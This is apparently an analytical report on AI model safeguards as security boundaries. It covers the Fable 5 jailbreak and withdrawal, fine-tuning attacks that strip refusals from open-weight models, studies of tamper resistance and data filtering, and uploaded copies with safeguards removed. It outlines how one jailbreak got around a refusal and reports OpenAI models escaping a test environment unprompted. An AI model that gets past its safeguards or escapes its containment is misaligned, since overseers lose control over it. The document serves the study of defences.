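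These advantages depend on conditions that can change. A repair helps only when people install it, and publishing one also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, all of which had repairs. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half. In other tests, the model took hours to write attacks that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Users who wait several weeks to install a repair therefore run a greater risk than they used to.

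Carlini and colleagues conclude that protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become considerably weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend randomising the kernel's memory layout, which they call a hard barrier. Microsoft classes it as defence in depth. The two descriptions are compatible. Patience alone is not enough to get past the randomisation, because an attacker usually needs a second flaw, but the designers accept that some attackers will find one.

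Defenders can also make a bypass harder to share or find. Napster, a service for exchanging music files, kept a central index of the files its users offered. After copyright owners went to court, Napster had to block searches for protected songs. The index shrank, and users left. The songs were still on people's computers, but finding them took more effort, which raises f in the formula. Biddle and colleagues expected this to have limited effect on popular material, because groups of friends would go on sharing it and the groups overlap.

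When people can bypass a safeguard easily and permanently, it mostly inconveniences honest users. Biddle and colleagues point out that a protected song is less useful to the buyer than an unprotected copy from a file-sharing network. Some software companies required customers to plug a small device into the computer before a program would run, and they lost sales to programs without this requirement.

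### Small obstacles

One objection is that most people are not determined attackers, and even a trivial obstacle will make many of them give up. Security research gives this some support. According to Biddle and colleagues, even a protection that is easy to break everywhere at once can be "highly effective" if people can only share within small, isolated groups, because most people in those groups will never come across the bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many unprotected computers of their day had features to prevent mistakes, and that anyone who got past these had probably done so on purpose. They refused to call this security, but such features rule out accidents and make it harder for a culprit to plead ignorance.

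This evidence comes mainly from people who wanted free music and films. They lose little by giving up, since they can buy or rent the same thing. Someone who wants to rob a company or hurt people may be much more persistent, and neither paper measures how many such people an obstacle stopped.

The value of a small obstacle also depends on how the damage is divided among offenders. Suppose that 950 casual offenders would each cause $100 of damage and 50 determined ones would each cause $10,000, for a total of $595,000. An obstacle that stops only the casual offenders, but all of them, reduces the number of offenders by 95% and the damage by only 16%. If all 1,000 would each cause the same amount of damage, it would prevent 95% of the damage. Small obstacles are therefore more useful against harms that many people each do a little of, such as harassment with faked images, than against harms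 where a few people could do most of the damage.

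## Where the boundary lies in hosted and downloadable models

A hosted model has a security boundary around its weights. Users send text to the provider's server and get text back, but no request lets them read or change the weights. If someone copied the files, the provider would treat it as a break-in and try to fix whatever allowed it. The separation fits the working definition because the server enforces it on every access and a violation counts as a flaw.

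This boundary does not cover what people can learn from the model's answers. A hacker can ask for help with an attack. A competitor can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. Providers rely on refusals and classifiers to stop such uses.

A reference monitor checks a table to see whether a user is allowed what they are asking for. Refusals and classifiers instead depend on estimating from the wording whether a request is harmful, and an engineer repairing a company's software may use the same words as a criminal trying to break into it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful or ambiguous, as well as some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but turns away more honest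 users.

Anthropic repairs its classifiers when it learns that someone has bypassed them. They are still bypassable safeguards, because the company expects occasional bypasses and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

A provider can also draw a boundary between groups of customers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards against hacking. Only a small number of approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer. The boundary was a check on the customer's account, which kept everyone else away from Mythos 5. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach an earlier restricted version of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). That was a failure of access control, unlike a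 jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic had predicted at launch.

### What a download changes

Publishing the weights removes the boundary around them, and this affects each kind of safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | While the provider hosts the model | Once people have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The model lacks the knowledge unless a user supplies it in the prompt | Users can also add the knowledge by retraining |
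| Training to refuse | Users can only try different prompts | Users can also change the weights that produce the refusals |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers, and the provider can update them | Run only if the downloader wants them to |
| Account checks and monitoring | The provider can notice misuse and close the account | No provider sees what the model is doing |
| Terms of use | The provider can cut off a customer who breaks them | The developer has to identify the offender and go to court |

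Filtering changes least when a model is released for download, because it never depended on the server. Refusal training is also included in the downloaded files, but it is less secure there. While the provider holds the weights, the boundary around them also protects the refusals, so a user can try to persuade the model to comply but cannot alter it. Someone who downloads the weights can alter them, which means the mechanism is no longer, in Anderson's terms, tamperproof against the person it is supposed to restrain.

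On a server, classifiers can redirect a request as well as block it. Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was not capable enough to complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Someone running downloaded weights would leave this step out. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it would also have published the model behind Mythos 5, with little except the trained refusals to prevent misuse.

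Jailbreaks are also easier to develop without monitoring. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts on a hosted model may lose their account before one succeeds. On a private computer, each failed attempt has almost no chance of being detected, so the attacker can keep trying until something works.

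The quickest penalty for breaking a hosted model's terms of use is closing the user's account, which the provider can do the same day without proving anything to a judge. This penalty is lost when the weights are downloadable, and the publisher usually does not know who has them.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 became the first widely used AI model that the US government forced off the market, after researchers found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic had kept the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was skilled at hacking. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock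 a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy first mentioned it on a White House call about something else. According to a source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

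Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

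On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a company source as saying that Anthropic was given 90 minutes, in a 1 p.m. call, to take down Fable and Mythos, without details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Representative Liccardo's office later questioned the order's legal basis in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026).

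Making the government's case, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the safeguards as the separation between a consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and he found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate such a weapon could be anything but serious. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences,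 perhaps within weeks.

Officials had other reasons for distrust. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic revoked the company's access at the government's request. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says that officials never mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

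In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

The two sides still disagree about what happened on 12 June. Sacks says that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

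Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave people nothing new. It repeated the work with other models, and several found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports a similar assessment from Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. Fable could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and helps both defenders and attackers. Only the restricted Mythos models could develop it into a complete attack without human help, and Amazon did not claim to have unlocked that ability.

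These tests are strong evidence about the bypass that Amazon found, but weaker evidence about the next one, which was at least part of what worried officials. Anthropic thought that people would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make finding one difficult, and to detect and shut down any attack that succeeded. A government whose own networks were not ready had some reason not to rely on this plan. But every provider's safeguards have narrow bypasses, so Anthropic argued that withdrawing models on these grounds would halt nearly all new releases. Officials answered that no competing model had reached the level of Mythos. That explains why they singled out Anthropic, but it does not show that the bypass gave access to anything at that level.

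Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and 126 when SC Media reported on it. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Some people in the field disliked the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said it contradicted itself and that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the government's order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

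Moussouris argued that there was no bypass, because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the repair is what defenders do every day. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defence.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour, but she was right that blocking it would have a downside for honest users. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and nobody can give such a figure for techniques not yet invented. Anthropic says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards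 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

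### What a provider can do after a bypass

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the order. When the model came back 19 days later, it had the new classifier, and nobody could keep using the old version. The company could also search its stored records for earlier uses of the technique. The episode is weaker evidence that monitoring catches bypasses, since Anthropic learned of this one from Amazon.

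Kimi K2.7, which passed the same tests, is an open-weight model. Moonshot AI could have published a replacement with stricter refusals, but it could not have made anyone switch to it. People usually install a Windows security update because the flaw it fixes puts their own computer at risk. A weak refusal puts other people at risk, so someone who wants to misuse the model has good reason to keep the old version.

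The power to withdraw a model puts those who depend on it at risk. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from Europe. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. For these customers, an important attraction of open weights is that neither a company nor a foreign government can take them back.

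### Hard cases

Many models are both hosted and downloadable. Several cloud companies, for example, ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 for their customers. A boundary separates those customers from the hosted copy of the weights, but a customer who dislikes the restrictions can download another copy. The boundary helps a business keep its own users from misusing its service, but it does much less to keep the model's abilities from a determined attacker with enough hardware to run it.

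If the customer rents only the computers and loads the weights onto them, the cloud company may have no way of telling that a language model is running, let alone what people are asking it. It can still close the account if it receives a complaint.

A developer might also give the weights only to users it has vetted. Anthropic vetted the organisations that used Mythos, but it kept the weights and gave them access through its service, so it could cut off the telecommunications company at the government's request. If the company had held the weights, Anthropic could only have asked it to delete them and trusted that it had done so.

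With shared weights, the protection is also only as good as the most careless recipient. Suppose that each of n organisations has an independent probability p of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 12 recipients and 87% with 200, which is roughly how many organisations were in Anthropic's programme for Mythos. One leak would be enough, because anyone who obtained the files could copy them for everyone else. The developer can choose recipients who have good boundaries around their own copies, but it cannot repair a boundary on somebody else's computers.

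A third possibility is to lock the weights to secure hardware. The developer encrypts them so that only a particular kind of chip can decrypt them, in a part of the chip that its owner cannot read. The customer can run the model in its own building and keep its data there, but cannot copy or retrain the model. This could qualify as a security boundary if the chip enforces these limits on every access and the manufacturer treats any extraction of the weights as a flaw. The chip could also require new permission from the developer every month, so the developer could withdraw the model.

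The weakness is that the adversary owns the chip and can work on it in private for as long as they like. The DVD studios had the same problem with their licensed players. Changing the keys often, as pay-television companies do, would not help much, because someone who extracts the weights once has the whole model. Even if the chip keeps the weights secure, people can still jailbreak the model, and the developer may not see their attempts. Because users cannot alter a model locked in this way, it is closer to a hosted model running in the customer's building than to an open-weight model.

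The last case is a model that never learned the dangerous material, for example because its developer filtered the training data. Jailbreaking such a model would not help a novice find out how to make a pathogen more infectious, because the model lacks that information. The attacker would have to add the missing capability. Absent capability is therefore a third category, distinct from security boundaries, which control access, and from safeguards that a jailbreak can defeat.

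Anthropic relied on a model's lack of capability as a safeguard in a hosted service when it sent risky requests for Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model. A user might be able to jailbreak Opus 4.8 too, but would gain less by doing so.

The protection an absent capability gives depends on what is missing. A user who has a few pages of missing text can paste them into the prompt. A large body of specialist knowledge is harder to replace, because somebody has to collect it, judge whether it is correct and retrain the model on it, and anyone able to do that has less need of the model's help. Gaps can also be smaller than the developer intended. Moonshot AI's cuts to the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its hacking score by less than ten points. Once one skilled person has filled a gap and published the result, everyone else can download it, so an absent capability is also open to a class break.

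Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is also blunter than a safeguard on a server, which can vary by user. Anthropic, for example, could offer one model in two forms, with stricter limits for the public than for approved defenders. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of a model, it is missing for everyone, including vaccine researchers with excellent credentials.

### Does a model contain any boundary?

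So far the only boundaries have been outside the model, in servers, account checks and chips. The EHO Musings blog post *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026) makes this a general rule, arguing that a security boundary can exist only where a model meets tools, permissions and other parts of a computer system. Training can make a model less inclined to break into computers, but something outside the model should still block any attempt that it hasn't checked and allowed.

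Anderson's three conditions support the first half of this rule. A reference monitor has to be small enough to verify. Kimi K3 is vastly larger than the operating system that Anderson thought too big, and no one can identify the weights behind K3's refusals and prove that they work in every case. A language model also has no separate mechanism that checks each request before it answers. It predicts the text of a refusal using the same calculation as any other answer, so a different prompt can lead to a different prediction. Anyone who downloads the model can also change its weights, which violates the condition that a reference monitor must be tamperproof.

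The distinction matters most for AI agents, which are models that can run programs, send messages or spend money. Suppose a company lets an agent read its customers' emails and draft replies. An attacker might write an email that tricks the agent into trying to forward the company's accounts. If the company's system gives the agent no access to the accounts, the attack fails even if the model is completely fooled. Limiting access works equally well with open and hosted models, because the company controls the permissions in both cases.

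Boundaries around tools can fail too. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, reports that during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another organisation's network, although nobody had told them to. The escape shows that moving the protection outside the model is no guarantee, especially when the model is good at finding flaws. It does not refute the rule, because people cross security boundaries from time to time and this was plainly a flaw to be fixed.

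As further support, EHO Musings cites OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT service. The effect is large, but it is poor evidence for a boundary, because standing instructions are text that works by influencing the model's behaviour. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some attempts. The finding shows that a model's surroundings can matter a great deal, even when they are only safeguards that can be bypassed.

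The post sums up its view in a formula, which its author arrived at in a chat with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Risk is proportional to

(reasoning × tools × authority × connectivity × persistence × scale) / (containment × monitoring × policy enforcement).

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula is best read as a list of things that matter. The author concludes from it that you can learn very little about safe design from whether a model's weights are open or closed. This seems right for a company that wants to run an agent safely, because the company chooses the tools and can contain and monitor an open-weight model as strictly as a hosted one.

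The conclusion is much weaker when the person running the model intends harm, because that person chooses the tools and permissions and does not want to contain anything. The provider of a hosted model still controls part of the formula's denominator, since it can monitor users and cut them off, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights controls all of it. The post says that open-weight models have no observability or revocability, which is hard to reconcile with calling the choice between hosted and downloadable models a detail.

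The remaining defence against such an attacker is the boundary around the target. A modified model has no special rights on a bank's network, so an attacker using one still has to break in. During the dispute over Fable 5, Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, urged the government to focus on strengthening such defences instead of policing models. This advice applies to hacking, where the victim's system can check each access. It helps less against a fraudster who uses the model to write convincing letters, or someone who follows its instructions in a private laboratory, because neither has to go through a computer that the victim controls.

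## How well built-in safeguards survive tampering

When an attack never passes through a computer the victim controls, the safeguards inside the model's weights may be the last ones left. Tamper resistance is how well these safeguards survive an adversary who can change the weights. Researchers usually measure it by retraining a protected model and counting the steps until the unwanted behaviour returns. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, based on a small batch of examples. Like any work factor, the count means little unless the attacker's tools and budget are also stated.

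Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of retraining can remove ordinary refusals.

### Early claims of durable safeguards

In 2024 two research teams announced safeguards that were supposed to last much longer. Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed representation noising, which trains a model to turn its internal processing of harmful questions into something like random noise. They applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

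Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which trains a safeguard against simulated attacks, mainly to suppress knowledge that would help someone build weapons. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they called it the first method to withstand their tests, which covered 28 adversaries and up to 5,000 steps of retraining.

Qi and colleagues repeated some of these tests with the published models and the original code. For representation noising, they changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them where the original code always kept the same order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three settings they tried, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

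Qi and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a multiple-choice biology test as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Guessing scores 25%, and the protected model scored about that before any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, with 1,000 steps per run. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score without TAR.

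The published results were not wrong, since they lay within the range of the repeated runs, but a real attacker can try more than once. An attack that works 30% of the time has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five attempts. TAR's average result against 28 adversaries is also a poor guide to its security, because an attacker would use whichever method worked best. In addition, 20 of the 28 adversaries were the same attack with different settings.

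Sometimes the attacker did not have to change the weights. An early TAR model scored no better than chance on the usual version of the biology test, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in its normal chat format and graded its full written answers. Retraining a later TAR model on harmless biology texts restored most of the lost knowledge, and 100 harmless examples largely undid representation noising. Material that did not contain the information could hardly have restored it if it had been gone, so these methods seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

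*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* originally claimed in its summary to resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the version presented at a conference in 2025 claimed only hundreds. Qi and colleagues recommend limited claims like this, similar to the ratings of safes.

### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

By 2026 researchers had proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but had tested them in such different ways that nobody could say which was best. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) designed *TamperBench* to compare them under the same conditions. The University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, led the work.

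Researchers tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two used harmless data, as a company might when adapting a model to its business, and seven were malicious. An automated search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and kind of tampering, for a total of 7,560 attempts.

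An AI grader then scored the model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search could have picked models that comply with every request but have lost much of their general ability. One attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, cut its general score from 59% to 18%.

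Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One attack was the most effective against 14 of the 21 models, but several others came close, so defending against that attack alone would not have helped much. Even the harmless retraining raised the scores.

TAR held up best, with a worst score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without an added defence. But TAR damaged the model before anyone attacked it. The protected model got only 18% of the general test right, while the undefended one got about 45%. The protected model lost some of those points by ignoring the requested answer format, but more lenient grading raised its score only to 24%.

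A less capable model also gives less specific and convincing answers to harmful requests, so part of TAR's advantage may come from lost ability rather than resistance to tampering. The size of the advantage depends on the grader too. A second automated grader gave TAR an average score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

Another defence, CRL, trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests differently, and left the model's general ability intact. It helped somewhat against accidental damage, with an average harmfulness score after retraining on harmless data of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without CRL. It made almost no difference against malicious attacks, where the worst score was 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it.

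Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two defences ruined the general ability of the Llama models, and attackers could still raise the average harmfulness score to 0.70 or more. With the remaining four, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the study reports this comparison.

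The defences did better against a weaker adversary, limited to 64 steps and to training data that was 2% harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster to this attack lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though on one Llama model it fell only to 0.41. The full-strength attack scored at least 0.82 however the defence was tuned. Such a defence might protect a company that retrains a model on carelessly collected data, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

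Larger models were no harder to alter. In a smaller trial, retraining on 64 harmful examples gave scores of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 40 times as many as the Llama model. An attacker would need far more hardware to retrain it, but nothing in the trial suggests that its refusals would be more resistant to retraining.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading ones that the team could alter despite their built-in safeguards. This is a little too strong, because the models were small by 2026 standards and several were base models, which have not yet had the training in which developers usually teach refusals. Hossain says more cautiously in the same article that current defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model will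 remain safe with anyone who chooses to modify it. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory, adds that the weaknesses may not be unique to open-weight models and that such models remain essential for research.

### Keeping knowledge out of a model

The Waterloo study covered only defences that make a model refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous things in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to compare models that differed only in their training data.

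The researchers wanted to filter the training data to remove the kind of biology that the multiple-choice test covers, such as the genetics of viruses and the history of bioterrorism. The test's designers chose this material as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. A language model listed distinctive terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects, and a program then searched the training data for those terms.

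The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program to check the suspicious documents in the final phase, and dropped 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. Filtering also removed many harmless documents, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

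O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the biology test, because a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. They left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

In the main attack, researchers retrained the models on the documents that had supplied the list of terms, which were very suitable material for an attacker. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, taking about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, describes filtering as more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

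Retraining on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic.

Filtering did not protect against attackers who supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model, each with a passage that contained the answer. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when they could read the passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it bad at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from having a model read it.

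The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct it first. This had no clear benefit, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Seventeen hours on two processors would cost $136 at an illustrative price of $4 per processor-hour. The researchers think the more serious obstacle is finding good training material. The collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

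That figure overstates the cost of the biology documents alone, because it also covers the tests themselves and material on other kinds of weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, though others would not have to if the first attacker published the result.

Filtering training data does not suit every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics, and that one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that pass the filter. The *Deep Ignorance* models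 were ill-equipped to do so, since their developers stopped training once the models could answer half of the standard biology questions correctly.

### Why missing information is no guarantee

Rosati's representation noising had failed under Qi and colleagues' tests. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether filtering was as durable as it looked. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they ask what a developer would need to know to certify, before release, that an attacker will need at least a certain number of training steps.

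The information in the weights is not a reliable basis for the certificate. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If a developer leaves a random sample of harmful documents out of the training data, the mutual information between that sample and the weights is zero, so nobody could learn anything about those particular documents by studying the weights. Rosati and colleagues show that an attacker might still need only a single step.

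Their argument rests on the fact that two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers but respond differently to training. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. It multiplies its input x, which is either 1 or −1, by both weights. The forbidden skill is to return x unchanged, so training tries to reduce the error

½(ab − 1)².

If the developer releases the model with a = 0, its output is always zero, whatever b is, and reveals nothing about the skill. With a step size of 1, each training step adds b(1 − ab) to a, and a(1 − ab) to b. If b is 1, the first step raises a to 1, and the model has mastered the skill. If b is 0, neither weight ever changes, so this attack will never succeed.

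Both versions give the same answers and contain no information about the skill. A certificate based on information alone would have to guarantee the same number of steps for both, so it could not guarantee more than one step. In real language models, too, some changes to the weights leave every answer the same but make the model learn faster or slower. A guarantee would have to hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can reach.

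Filtering is also limited because the harmless documents it leaves in may give the model most of the background it needs to learn the removed material quickly.

Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. They changed the weights in a way that took little compute and did not alter the models' answers, then retrained each model for 293 steps on 1,172 questions from the biology test. They repeated each attack three times and held out 100 questions to measure what the models had learned beyond the training questions.

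| Model | Score on practised questions | Score on the 100 new questions | Steps to reach 60% on practised questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The change let the filtered model catch up with the published unfiltered one on the practised questions. It also made an unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the dangerous documents, look more resistant than a filtered one. In a separate experiment, the team had trained a tiny language model to lose a skill. In a single comparison, the same kind of change cut the number of steps needed to relearn the skill from 280 to 25.

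The mathematical result proves that missing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much filtering helps in practice. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the faster filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, that difference could be due to chance or to a real benefit of filtering.

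The comparison is also lopsided. An attacker who can speed up the filtered model could presumably try the same with the unfiltered one, but Rosati and colleagues don't report trying this. They also used the standard biology test, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A model that practises on more than a thousand such questions may learn to spot likely answers in addition to learning biology. The filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, about the same as always picking the longest answer.

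Rosati and colleagues overstate these results when they suggest that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect". Elsewhere in the paper they say that it may still slow an attack and that they dispute only its use as a guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues had not offered a guarantee, and had warned that other attacks would probably recover more knowledge than theirs did. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the measured resistance came from the missing knowledge. Running the fastest attack on each model for longer would help to decide that.

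### Modified copies in circulation

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Many were still there in November.

Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. The same maker still offers other unrestricted models there, including one that the maker says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people also advertise their copies for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. The rule is difficult to enforce partly because a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for crime.

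Some of these copies are made from very capable models. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed. These results make it plausible that a modified copy could help an attacker, but neither set of tests measured how much it would help.

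The count of 6,500 shows that removal is common and that even a novice can find the resulting models, but it is a poor measure of harm. One popular model can account for many entries because people upload it in several sizes and file formats, and some of the models may be too small or too old to be much use to a criminal. The tags also record only what uploaders claim. But the count leaves out untagged copies, copies on other sites and private copies.

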